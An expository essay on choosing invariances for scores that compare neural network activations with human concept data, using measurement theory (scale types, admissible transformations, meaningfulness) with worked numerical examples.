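# Which invariances a measure of agreement between model representations and human concepts should have

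## Comparing a network's activations with human concepts

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a word, through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit produces one number for the input, called its activation. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and psychology compare these activations with records of how people label, rate or compare the same inputs, to find out whether the network organises them in a similar way to people. This work is part of the study of representational alignment, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree.

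A comparison normally produces a single agreement score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty ways to compute such a score for a pair of networks, and several of these can also be used to compare a network with people. Different measures can give conflicting results for the same activations, largely because each is sensitive to some differences and not to others.

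### Activations as a matrix

Suppose a researcher shows a network $n$ inputs and records the activations of one layer with $p$ units. The layer's representation of those inputs is an $n \times p$ matrix $X$. Row $i$, written $x_i$, holds the layer's activations for input $i$, so it is a point in $p$-dimensional space. Column $j$ holds the activations of unit $j$ across all the inputs.

Two such matrices cannot be compared by subtracting one from the other. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, point out that the units of two networks have no direct correspondence, even when the networks are the same size. Reordering the columns of $X$ gives a matrix at a nonzero entry-by-entry distance from the original, although the order of the units was arbitrary. Comparing a network with human concepts is harder still, since no column of $X$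 is labeled with a concept such as "danger".

### What people supply

The simplest human concept data are labels, such as a column of ones and zeros marking which photographs contain a bird. Ratings are more detailed. In *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), groups of 25 people used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate every item in a category on one feature. One category contained 34 animals, with features such as size and danger. Labels and ratings both fit into a matrix $Y$ with the same $n$ rows as $X$ and one column per concept.

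Other data record only relations between inputs. Caramazza, Hersh and Torgerson (1976), in *Subjective Structures and Operations in Semantic Memory*, showed fifteen students all 435 pairs of thirty animal names and asked them to rate each pair from 1 (very similar) to 9 (very dissimilar). Ratings like these fill an $n \times n$ table with no concept columns. Multidimensional scaling can then give the items coordinates, by placing them in a space so that the distances between them match the judged dissimilarities. Here it gave four dimensions. Two separated birds, fish and mammals, and the other two looked like size and ferocity, as in earlier studies of mammals. But Caramazza and colleagues had rotated the whole arrangement before they interpreted its axes, which they could do because distances alone do not determine which way the axes point.

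*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) notes that people use numerical similarity scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. Triplet tasks avoid numerical ratings. A participant sees three items and either picks the odd one out or decides which of two is more like the third. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) uses 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made about the 1,854 everyday objects in the THINGS collection.

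None of these designs gives a definitive measure of similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites an old objection by the psychologist Amos Tversky, that people's similarity judgments shift with context and can even be asymmetric, whereas distances are always symmetric. In an example from Grand and colleagues, dolphins and alligators are alike in size but very different in danger, so how similar people judge them to be depends on which feature the question brings to mind.

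A toy case is small enough to check by hand. People rate four animals on size and danger, with −1 for small or harmless and 1 for large or dangerous:

| Animal | Size | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | −1 | −1 |
| Wasp | −1 | 1 |
| Cow | 1 | −1 |
| Tiger | 1 | 1 |

The animals sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 2. Mouse and wasp are 2 apart, and mouse and tiger, on opposite corners, are $\sqrt{2^2+2^2} \approx 2.83$ apart. By this table, the mouse is therefore more like the wasp than like the tiger. Each column averages zero and the two columns are uncorrelated, which would rarely be true of real ratings of animals.

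### Three ways to compare

The most literal method matches individual axes by looking for one column of $X$ that behaves like one column of $Y$. For the four animals, that would mean finding one unit for size and another for danger. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a set of features, most of them inactive for any given input. The procedure treats each feature as on or off and matches each human-annotated attribute to the feature with the highest F1 score. The score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the feature's "on" cases that have the attribute, and recall $R$ is the share of cases with the attribute in which the feature is on. If a feature is on for ten images, eight of which show wings, and the set has sixteen winged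 images, then $P = 0.8$, $R = 0.5$ and $F_1 \approx 0.62$.

Researchers can also match tables instead of columns. For each side separately, they compute an $n \times n$ table of distances or similarities between inputs, then compare the two tables. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the entries, often by rank. With four animals there are six entries to correlate, one per pair. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of inner products instead of distances. As Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) explain in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, this works because each input is characterised by its relations to the other inputs, so nobody has to know which unit in one system corresponds to which in the other. Triplet scores also use the table, three entries at a time. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) takes the pair with the highest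 cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two rows) as the model's choice in each triplet. The score is the fraction of triplets on which people left that same pair together.

The remaining option is to fit a map, which means finding the transformation that brings $X$ closest to $Y$ and scoring how close they get. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) order such measures by how much freedom the map has. Soft matching can only pair up units, Procrustes analysis can rotate or reflect the whole space, and linear regression can use any linear map. A probe is also a fitted map, a small model trained to predict a concept from the activations. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) fits linear maps to both $X$ and $Y$ at once.

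A measure of agreement must limit which maps it allows between representations. In a high-dimensional space, some nonlinear map will probably carry almost any representation onto any other, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that even linear regression can be too flexible. Testing the fitted map on held-out inputs helps, but it does not determine how flexible the map should be.

Matching an axis and fitting a map can give quite different results for the same concept. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) compares them by dividing the F1 of the best single feature by the F1 of a linear probe, for each visual class that the probe decodes reliably. A ratio of one half would mean that the probe can decode the class but no single feature tracks it well.

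The choice of measure sometimes makes little difference. Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 language models with people and found that Procrustes, CKA and RSA scores were highly correlated. However, they compared coordinates derived from triplet choices made by the models and the people, and the scores may be less correlated for raw activations.

### Invariance

Write $s(X, Y)$ for an agreement score and $T$ for a transformation that turns the matrix $X$ into another matrix $T(X)$. The score is invariant under $T$ if

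$$s(T(X), Y) = s(X, Y)$$

for every representation $X$ and every set of human data $Y$. One case in which the score happens not to move is not enough.

Invariance is defined for one side of the comparison at a time, and a measure can be invariant to a change on one side but not to the same kind of change on the other. For example, linear regression from activations $X$ to ratings $Y$ can be scored by the share of the ratings' total variance that it explains. Any invertible linear change to $X$ leaves this score the same, because the regression weights adjust to undo it. Stretching the danger column of $Y$ gives errors about danger more weight, so the score generally changes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) records this asymmetry in its comparison of measures.

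If neither of two transformations changes a score, applying one after the other doesn't change it either, so the score may be invariant to far more transformations than its designer intended.

Invariances of this kind cannot correct for a poor choice of inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski asked whether trained speech models recover the acoustic layout of vowels better than simple spectral features do. The gap between the two was 0.0545. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed that gap by 0.146 on average.

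### From mild to severe

The transformations that matter most for these scores run roughly from mild to severe:

| Transformation | New matrix | What always survives | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | $X + \mathbf{1}b^{\top}$ (the same vector $b$ added to every row) | Distances between inputs | Angles measured from the origin |
| Isotropic scaling | $aX$, with $a > 0$ | Angles and ratios of distances | The size of the distances |
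| Permutation of units | $XP$ (columns reordered) | Distances, angles and the contents of each column | Which column stands where |
| Orthogonal transformation | $XQ$, with $Q^{\top}Q = I$ | Distances and angles | The contents of any column |
| Invertible linear transformation | $XA$, with $A$ invertible | Whatever a linear formula can read from the rows | Distances, angles and their order |
| Any one-to-one map | $f(x_i)$ in place of each $x_i$ | Which inputs share a row | Everything else |

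The order is only rough, because one set of transformations does not always contain the one before it. Permutations are orthogonal, orthogonal transformations are linear and invertible, and invertible linear transformations are one-to-one. Scaling and shifts do not fit this nesting. Doubling all coordinates is linear but not orthogonal, and a shift is not linear because it moves the origin.

In the catalogue by Klabunde and colleagues, the plain Procrustes distance is invariant to rotations but changes with scale. The eigenspace overlap score, also in the catalogue, is invariant to every invertible linear transformation but changes when the data are shifted. Many researchers subtract each column's mean before making a comparison, which makes the result invariant to shifts whether or not they intended it. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) introduces a score that is invariant to permutations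 but not rotations, and uses it to test whether separately trained networks learn similar units.

Invariance to every invertible linear transformation is a stronger requirement than invariance to orthogonal ones. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves that scores which use only the order of similarities are invariant to shifts, isotropic scaling and orthogonal transformations, but not to every invertible linear transformation, since stretching some directions more than others can reverse which of two pairs is closer. It is easy to impose the stronger requirement by accident, by asking for invariance to orthogonal transformations and also to separate rescaling of each column, which resembles a change of units. As Kornblith and colleagues observe, a score with both invariances is invariant to every invertible linear transformation. This is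 because any invertible matrix can be broken down into an orthogonal transformation, a separate stretch along each axis and another orthogonal transformation.

The most permissive measures compare only the information that representations contain. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) first defines two representations as similar when they contain exactly the same information about the input, a condition that any one-to-one recoding meets. The paper then restricts what an observer can compute from a representation, and shows that two representations that differ for a rigid observer may be identical for a more expressive one. The four animals show why some restriction is needed. Any four distinct points can be mapped one-to-one onto the four corners of the human square, so a measure invariant to all such maps would give every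 network with different activations for the four animals the same score as an exact copy of the human table.

### How much to ignore

Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine two systems, one that devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another that does the reverse. Linear regression would score the two as identical, because either signal can be recovered from either system. RSA would score them as very dissimilar, because distances in the first system depend almost entirely on A and in the second almost entirely on B. Both calculations are correct, but only RSA treats the share of neurons given to each signal as part of the representation rather than an accident of how the system stores it.

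A score should ignore arbitrary details, such as the order in which software numbered the units, but if it ignores too much, it treats different things as the same. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright"; a score that treats a rotated version as equivalent ignores the meaning given to that axis. Wu and colleagues also found a practical drawback of flexibility. Among 35 vision models, RSA separated families with different architectures or training methods most sharply, while linear regression, which is more flexible, did so less well. However, a score that is good at telling networks apart need not be the right one for comparing a network with people.

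Which changes to the activations an agreement score should ignore depends on what the numbers on each side of the comparison represent. Measurement theory, which studies how numbers represent facts, has dealt with simpler cases of this problem. For example, converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes every reading but not the temperature being measured. Measurement theory calls such changes admissible transformations.

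## Admissible transformations and meaningful statements

Whether a change of numbers is admissible depends on which facts the numbers record. Squaring a list of Celsius temperatures, unlike converting it to Fahrenheit, loses some of those facts, because equal differences in temperature no longer correspond to equal differences between the numbers. The representational theory of measurement, the dominant account, makes this precise by starting with the facts and then assigning numbers to represent them.

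### From facts to numbers

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call the starting point an empirical structure. It consists of a set of things and the relations that an experimenter observes among them. If a listener hears sounds in pairs and judges which is louder, the things are the sounds and the relation is "at least as loud as", written $a \succsim b$. Measuring loudness then means giving each sound $a$ a number $f(a)$ so that

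$$f(a) \ge f(b) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad a \succsim b.$$

A map like $f$, which turns relations among things into matching relations among numbers, is a homomorphism. It can assign the same number to two things, as it does here for two equally loud sounds.

The existence problem is whether any such map is possible. For a ranking, the listener must be able to compare any two sounds, and the comparisons must be transitive: if $a$ is at least as loud as $b$, and $b$ as $c$, then $a$ is at least as loud as $c$. If a listener finds $a$ louder than $b$, $b$ louder than $c$, and $c$ louder than $a$, no numbers fit, because they would have to satisfy $f(a) > f(b) > f(c) > f(a)$. A claim to have measured something is therefore partly a claim that the data meet conditions like these, which can be tested and found false.

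The uniqueness problem is how many maps would work and how they differ. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, explains it with rigid rods. If only the order of three rods matters, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 record it, and 1, 2 and 10 record it equally well. But people can also lay rods end to end. Write $a \circ b$ for two rods joined in this way, and require that

$$f(a \circ b) = f(a) + f(b).$$

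If the third rod is exactly as long as the other two together, then 1, 2 and 3 still fit but 1, 2 and 10 do not. Only the choice of unit, such as inches or centimetres, remains free, and changing it multiplies every number by the same positive constant. Each further relation the numbers must match can rule out more maps and so leave fewer admissible transformations.

The answer also depends on what the arithmetic represents. In another of Hand's examples, someone joins two rods at right angles and measures the distance between their free ends. Rods of length 3 and 4 then combine to give 5, so their squared lengths add ($9 + 16 = 25$) but their ordinary lengths don't. A ruler marked in squared lengths therefore works if addition represents joining rods at right angles, but gives wrong answers if addition is taken to represent laying them end to end.

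### Stevens's scale types

The best-known classification of measurements by their admissible transformations is older than this theory. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its nineteen members failed to agree, and one argued that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what it meant to add two sensations. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose own scale of loudness had been their test case, responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He proposed that measurement takes several forms, which differ in how freely the numbers can change. This table gives his four scale types and a fifth, the absolute scale:

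| Scale type | What the numbers record | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which items are the same | Any one-to-one substitution | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Also which item has more | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also which differences are equal | $x' = ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Also which ratios are equal | $x' = ax$, with $a > 0$ | Length |
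| Absolute | The number itself | None, except leaving it alone | A count of people |

In 1946 Stevens classed counting as a ratio scale. Luce and Suppes treat it as an absolute scale, because a count, such as the population of California, is a definite number with no unit to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Stevens later separated ratio scales that have a natural unit from those that don't.

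When a scale's type is in doubt, Stevens suggested finding out how its values could change while the scale still served all its earlier purposes. If adding a constant does no harm, the scale is not a ratio scale. If squaring or cubing the values does no harm either, it isn't an interval scale. If swapping any two values does no harm, it is only nominal. The scale type can depend on how the values are used. Squared ratings of danger from 0 to 100 still identify the most dangerous animal, but they no longer show whether a wasp is as far above a mouse as a tiger is above a wasp.

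The idea of classifying by transformations came from geometry. In what became known as the Erlangen programme, Felix Klein proposed in 1872 that each kind of geometry studies the properties that a particular group of transformations leaves unchanged. A group is a set of transformations that includes the result of applying any two in turn and the reverse of each one. School geometry studies the properties that shifts, rotations, reflections and isotropic scaling leave unchanged. Adding every invertible linear transformation gives a larger group, which still keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel.

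Klein's groups are useful here because Stevens's scale types describe one number per item, whereas a network layer gives each input a point in a many-dimensional space. Luce and Suppes point out that measurement can use geometries, as in multidimensional scaling, as well as single numbers. Caramazza and colleagues rotated their map of animals, which was an admissible transformation in this sense.

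### Meaningful statements

A statement about measured values is meaningful, in the technical sense, if its truth value stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales involved. A false statement can therefore be meaningful, as long as it stays false under all of these transformations. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes the mathematician Fred Roberts, who traced this definition to work by Patrick Suppes in 1959 and Suppes and Joseph Zinnes in 1963.

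Suppose one day reaches 10 °C and the next reaches 20 °C. The second number is twice the first. In Fahrenheit the same days reach 50 and 68 degrees, and the ratio is 1.36. "The second day was twice as hot" is therefore not meaningful for these scales. Ratios of differences do survive. A rise from 20 to 40 °C is twice a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees. The algebra shows why this always works:

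$$\frac{(ax_1+b)-(ax_2+b)}{(ax_3+b)-(ax_4+b)} = \frac{x_1-x_2}{x_3-x_4}.$$

The constant $b$ cancels in each difference, and $a$ cancels in the ratio.

With ordinal data, even comparing averages can fail. Suppose one group of people gives the ratings 1 and 5, and another gives 2 and 3. The first group has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. Now recode the values 1, 2, 3 and 5 as 1, 4, 5 and 6, which keeps their order. The first group now averages 3.5 and the second 4.5. Under any recoding $f$, the first group has the higher mean exactly when

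$$f(5) - f(3) > f(2) - f(1),$$

so the comparison of means depends on whether the step from 3 to 5 is larger than the step from 1 to 2. Ordinal data contain no information about that. By contrast, "the highest single rating came from the first group" is true before and after the recoding.

Stevens expressed his rule in terms of permissible statistics, with means for interval scales and medians for ordinal ones. Hand argues that the rule should apply to statements instead, a change he credits to Adams and colleagues in 1965. The statement that one city is warmer on average than another is meaningful because converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect whether it is true, even though the means change. But the statement that the first city's mean plus the second's equals the third's is not meaningful. If the means are 10, 20 and 30 °C, it is true in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit, where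 it becomes $50 + 68 = 86$. Both statements use means from the same interval scale, so whether a mean is appropriate doesn't depend on the scale type alone.

### Applying the definition to both sides

An agreement score $s(X, Y)$ takes in two sets of numbers, and each set has its own admissible transformations. Call those of the representation $G$ and those of the human data $H$. For the value of the score to be meaningful, it must satisfy

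$$s(g(X), h(Y)) = s(X, Y)$$

for every $g$ in $G$ and every $h$ in $H$, whatever $X$ and $Y$ are. The two sets can be very different. On the model side, $G$ depends on which changes to the activations leave the relevant facts about the network alone, including changes that the network's later weights can offset. On the human side, $H$ depends on whether people's ratings or similarity judgments record only an order or something richer. Choosing one invariance for both sides merely because it makes the formula symmetrical has no basis in measurement theory.

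Researchers often want only a ranking, such as "layer 1 agrees with people better than layer 2". Following Hand's advice, that statement must then keep its truth value when each layer undergoes its own admissible transformation and when the shared human data undergo another. This condition is weaker than requiring the scores to stay fixed. For example, suppose the score is the covariance between a layer's table of distances and people's table of dissimilarities. Doubling all the human dissimilarities doubles every layer's score, so the ranking does not change. Doubling the activations of layer 1 doubles only that layer's score and can put it ahead. If both changes are admissible, a ranking by covariance meets the condition for the human data but not for the layers. Correlation avoids this problem by dividing out the scale of each table.

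### Too little invariance and too much

Suppose people rate how different each pair of three fruits is on a scale from 1 to 9. They give lemon and orange a 4, lemon and banana a 5, and orange and banana a 6. The distances between the same pairs, in the same order, are 4, 5 and 6 in model A and 4, 5 and 8 in model B.

| Human ratings | Correlation with model A | Correlation with model B | Rank correlation with either |
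|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 4, 5, 8 (same order) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the ratings record only an order, the two rows are equally good codings of the same human data. Ordinary correlation then has too little invariance, because which model scores higher depends on the coding. Rank correlation gives both models a perfect score under either coding.

Now suppose that the ratings form an interval scale, so that people found the step from 4 to 5 as large as the step from 5 to 6. In model B the second step is three times the first, which is a real disagreement with people. Rank correlation cannot detect it. This is an example of excess invariance, where the score stays the same under a transformation that changes the facts it was supposed to reflect. The formula is the same in both cases, but the human ratings record different facts.

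A single score can be both too sensitive and too invariant. The eigenspace overlap score has both faults for a researcher who cares only about distances between inputs, because it changes under shifts, which preserve those distances, but not under invertible linear transformations, many of which alter them.

Too little invariance is easier to detect than too much, because the researcher can apply admissible transformations and see whether the conclusion changes. Hand describes a clinical trial in which patients' responses were classed as none, mild, moderate or severe. An analyst can set the extremes to 0 and 1, vary the middle two over all values that preserve the order, and check whether the result always holds. Recoding cannot reveal excess invariance, because the score stays the same whether or not the facts have changed. The researcher must instead construct two cases that differ in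 the relevant fact, as models A and B do, and check whether their scores differ.

An analysis can legitimately use less information than the data contain. In Hand's example, someone compares two sticks only by which is longer, even though length has a ratio scale. Rank correlation is likewise legitimate when the claim is only that a model orders pairs of fruits as people do. It would be a mistake, however, to report a rank correlation of 1.00 as evidence that the model reproduces the sizes of the differences.

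### Football numbers and the choice of facts

The most famous attack on Stevens's rules is a comic story. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), a retired professor sells shirt numbers to college football teams from a vending machine. The numbers only tell players apart, so they are nominal. When the first-year students complain that theirs are too low, a statistician ignores the professor's protests and calculates means. The machine's whole stock has a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the 1,600 numbers sold to the first-years average 50.3. The test statistic is

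$$\frac{54.3 - 50.3}{16.0} \times \sqrt{1600} = 10,$$

and a deviation that large has a probability of less than 1 in 100 in a random sample, whatever the distribution. The statistician concludes that someone has probably tampered with the machine. Asked how he can do this with nominal numbers, he replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from".

His conclusion is sensible, but he reached it by averaging nominal data. Critics of Stevens have cited the story ever since as proof that scale types are irrelevant to statistics.

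Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, reply that the conclusion concerns the machine's bias towards low numbers, not the players, and show that this bias has an interval scale. Drawing from two machines in turn gives a combined machine whose mean is halfway between the two original means, so machines with means of 50 and 54 combine to give 52. Any transformation of the form $ax + b$ preserves that relation, but squaring does not, because the average of $50^2$ and $54^2$ is 2,708, while $52^2$ is 2,704. The statistician was therefore using a mean on an interval scale, as Stevens recommended.

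The test also detects only tampering that shifts the mean. If the culprits had removed all the numbers from 1 to 30 and from 70 to 99, they would have changed the stock drastically, but the mean might have barely moved.

This reply is convincing, but it means that scale type depends on the property the numbers represent as well as on the numbers themselves. The same shirt numbers are nominal when they record who is who and interval when they record the machine's bias. Some critics had raised this point as an objection to Stevens. Zand Scholten and Borsboom accept it because it is part of the representational theory.

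A matrix of activations can record several things, so its admissible transformations depend on what is being compared. If the comparison is about what a linear formula can compute from a layer, every invertible linear transformation is admissible. Far fewer are admissible if it is about how far apart the layer places its inputs.

Hand gives a related warning about averaging duration and speed. Suppose two groups walk 12 kilometres. In group A, one person takes 2 hours and the other takes 6, so their speeds are 6 and 2 kilometres per hour. In group B, both take 3.2 hours, at 3.75 kilometres per hour. Group A takes longer on average, 4 hours against 3.2, but also has the higher average speed, 4 kilometres per hour against 3.75. These results don't conflict if the researcher is interested in duration and speed themselves. But a researcher who treats both as measures of one underlying quickness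 knows only how the walkers rank, and should not average either. The same problem can arise with distances and similarities between activations. If a nonlinear formula converts one into the other, averaging distances and averaging similarities can favour different models.

### Doing without underlying facts

Some researchers would define a property as whatever a fixed procedure measures, which Hand calls operational measurement. For example, if everyone ranks rocks against the same ten reference samples, numbered 1 to 10, they can compute average hardness, reproduce one another's results and make useful predictions. On this view, the numbers don't represent an independent set of facts, so they have no admissible transformations and the question of meaningfulness does not arise.

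An agreement score can be defended in the same way. A laboratory could define similarity as the output of CKA on a standard set of images and use it to track changes between versions of a network. That is reasonable for monitoring, which mainly requires consistency, but it is not enough to support the claim that a network organises animals as people do. Whether that claim is true does not depend on which formula the laboratory chose, so if CKA and RSA give conflicting results, calling each correct by definition leaves the question unanswered.

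### Whether invariance is enough

Even within the representational theory, a lack of invariance is a stronger reason to reject a statement than invariance is to accept one. A statement whose truth value changes between equally good scales depends on an arbitrary choice, but a statement whose truth value never changes may still have no useful content. For example, a score that gives 0.5 to every network measures nothing, even though it is invariant under every transformation of the model representations and the human concepts.

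A stricter proposal is that a meaningful statement must be definable from the relations people observed. Hand traces this proposal to Weitzenhoffer in 1951, and Adams and colleagues also considered it. A statement can be invariant and still fail this standard. For example, if one group has ordinal ratings 2 and 5 and another has 1 and 3, the first group has the higher mean under every increasing recoding $f$, because $f(5) > f(3)$ and $f(2) > f(1)$. The comparison of means is invariant for these data, but nothing in a ranking corresponds to adding ratings.

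Hand's analysis largely explains such cases. The means keep their order because, when both groups are sorted, each rating in the first is higher than its counterpart in the second. Comparing the means is an indirect way of stating this fact about ranks. But Hand also notes a proof by Luce and colleagues that definability is, in general, a narrower standard than invariance.

The result of an invariance test also depends on which transformations are tested. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) defines scale type by the symmetries of the underlying structure, meaning the ways of rearranging its members that preserve every relation among them. An irregular structure may have no symmetries except leaving everything in place, and then every statement about it passes the test. One example is an endless queue of people numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where only their order matters. No rearrangement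 of the whole queue preserves that order, so even "this person has an even number" counts as invariant. Adding 1 to everyone's number preserves the order and turns even numbers into odd ones, but it is not a symmetry because it leaves nobody at number 1.

Roberts (1980) argues in *On Luce's Theory of Meaningfulness* that the theory must consider symmetries and the broader class of maps called endomorphisms. The basic justification for invariance also remained unsettled. Falmagne and Narens (1983) relied on the concept to derive possible forms of scientific laws but called it "ill-understood".

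Given these objections, the two-sided criterion can rule out an agreement score if the conclusions drawn from it depend on arbitrary coding, but it cannot show that a score that passes responds to the facts of interest. Checking for excess invariance is therefore a separate task.

### Scale types as modelling choices

Larroulet Philippi objected in 2021 to Stevens's short list of scale types because researchers often know more than an order but less than an interval scale requires. For example, they may know that equal steps on a questionnaire represent smaller and smaller increases in the attribute. In that case, only some increasing functions are admissible transformations.

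Such partial knowledge can be enough to settle a comparison. The ratings 1 and 5 have a higher mean than 2 and 3 whenever the gap between 3 and 5 is larger than the gap between 1 and 2. If a researcher has evidence that the gaps between adjacent ratings never shrink towards the top of the scale, the comparison holds even though the exact spacing is unknown.

In *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, Rizza (2025) replies that measurement theory never forbade such cases. A theorem by Alper and Narens leaves very few scale types for certain attributes, but it relies on assumptions that a researcher can drop, including that the values form a continuum, that the attribute is highly symmetric, and that every admissible transformation has an admissible reverse. On Rizza's account, scientists choose how to describe the facts and use the theory to work out what follows from that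 description. The reason for caution with ordinal averages is practical, since anyone can manipulate them by stretching or shrinking the gaps between values. *Representation in measurement* (2021) also keeps the theory as a formal foundation while dropping stronger claims about how measurement works in practice.

Rizza also answers Eran Tal's criticism that the theory assumes scientists first observe relations without numbers and only then assign numbers to them. Some models in the theory instead begin with numbers that people assigned to stimuli such as sounds, and use conditions on those numbers to find the underlying relations. Comparisons with neural networks need this second approach because activations are already numbers. Nobody built them as a homomorphism from known facts about concepts, so researchers have to argue for the facts they take the activations to record.

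### Whether the attribute is a quantity

The psychologist Joel Michell makes a more basic objection in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997). He argues that psychologists adopted a definition of measurement that drew attention away from the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative. He distinguishes this from the instrumental task of building a procedure to estimate the attribute's amount. In *Representational measurement theory*, Michell (2021) partly blames Stevens, who in his view used the idea of measurement as numerical coding to endorse psychology's existing ambitions.

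Michell is a realist who holds that numbers are ratios between quantities, so measuring means discovering ratios that already exist. A researcher can reject that view of number and still accept his point about evidence. A slider from 0 to 100 produces numbers with differences and ratios whether or not danger has either. Fitting a statistical model to the answers may not help much. Michell (2004) argues that psychologists' claims of measurement based on item response models, which infer a hidden trait from test answers, depend entirely on an assumption about how errors are distributed.

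The representational theory offers a partial answer, because data can fail some of its existence conditions. In additive conjoint measurement, which Luce and Tukey introduced in 1964, researchers observe only how two attributes jointly order a set of cases. Suppose people rank animals by how threatening they seem, and the animals vary in size and aggression. If the larger of two equally calm animals seems more threatening, the larger of two equally aggressive ones must seem more threatening too. When this and several stronger conditions hold, the ranking alone supports interval scales for both attributes. When they fail, the additive model is wrong, however precise the ratings look. Without evidence of this kind, ratings of 80 for a tiger and 40 for a wasp show that people find the tiger more threatening, but not whether "twice as threatening" means anything.

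## The scale type of human concept data

Labels, ratings, similarity judgments and odd-one-out choices each leave a different set of transformations admissible on the human side of a comparison.

### Labels

Category labels form a nominal scale. If a researcher codes birds, fish and mammals as 1, 2 and 3, any other three distinct numbers would work equally well, so a correlation with the codes is not meaningful. For example, in a sample with one animal of each kind, a unit whose activation is 0 for the bird and the fish and 1 for the mammal has a correlation of 0.87 with the codes. If the fish and the mammal swap codes, the correlation drops to 0. Giving each category its own column of ones and zeros avoids this problem, because recoding the categories then only reorders the columns.

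With two categories, any recoding has the form $ax + b$, so it can change the sign of a correlation but not its size. Swapping the categories can, however, change the size of the F1 score. In the earlier example, the feature switched on for ten images, including eight of the sixteen that showed wings, which gave an F1 of about 0.62. Suppose the set has 100 images and the researcher instead scores how well the feature's "off" state matches the absence of wings. F1 then rises to 0.94, because the feature is off for 82 of the 84 wingless images. Anyone who uses F1 assumes that one value marks the concept and the other only its absence.

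Treating a zero as the absence of a property is usually reasonable, but it can fail when labels come from lists of properties. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) point out in *VICE* that people may leave out a general property such as "is an animal" and still mention that something is found in Florida. A zero then means only that nobody mentioned the property.

### Ratings

Ratings put items in order, so any strictly increasing transformation of them is admissible unless there is evidence about the spacing between values. Researchers nevertheless tend to average ratings across people, which requires even more than an interval scale for each person. Suppose Ann rates the danger of a wasp at 40 and a cow at 30, while Ben rates them at 20 and 60. The cow has the higher mean, 45 against 30. If Ann's ratings form an interval scale, replacing each rating $x$ with $8x - 230$ is admissible,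 and hers become 90 and 10. The wasp then has the higher mean, 55 against 35. Comparing the means is meaningful only if one point represents the same difference in danger on Ann's scale as on Ben's. Standardising each person's ratings gives them a common unit only by convention.

Each feature also has its own unit. In the square of four animals, the mouse is 2 away from both the wasp and the cow. Doubling all the danger ratings moves the wasp to a distance of 4 and leaves the cow at 2. The ratings don't determine how much a step in danger should count relative to a step in size, so they identify the axes but not the distances between animals.

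### From ranked pairs to a map

Pairwise judgments give information about distances but don't identify axes. If people's dissimilarity ratings are only ordinal, the admissible transformations are the strictly increasing functions, with the same function applied to every rating in the table.

Multidimensional scaling turns such a table into a map. Dzhafarov and Colonius distinguish a metric version, in which distances on the map are proportional to the dissimilarities, from the more usual version, in which the two only have to increase together. Shepard (1962) described a computer program that reconstructs a set of points from nothing more than an unknown monotonic function of the distances between them. Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, objected that most approaches had left the relation between distances and dissimilarities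 vague, and added an explicit measure of fit, known as stress:

$$\text{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (d_{ij} - \hat d_{ij})^2}{\sum d_{ij}^2}}.$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ on the map, and the $\hat d_{ij}$ are the numbers that come closest to those distances while keeping the order of people's dissimilarities. The program moves the points to make stress as small as possible. Stress has the right invariances for ordinal data, because recoding the dissimilarities without changing their order leaves every $\hat d_{ij}$ unchanged, and enlarging the map multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

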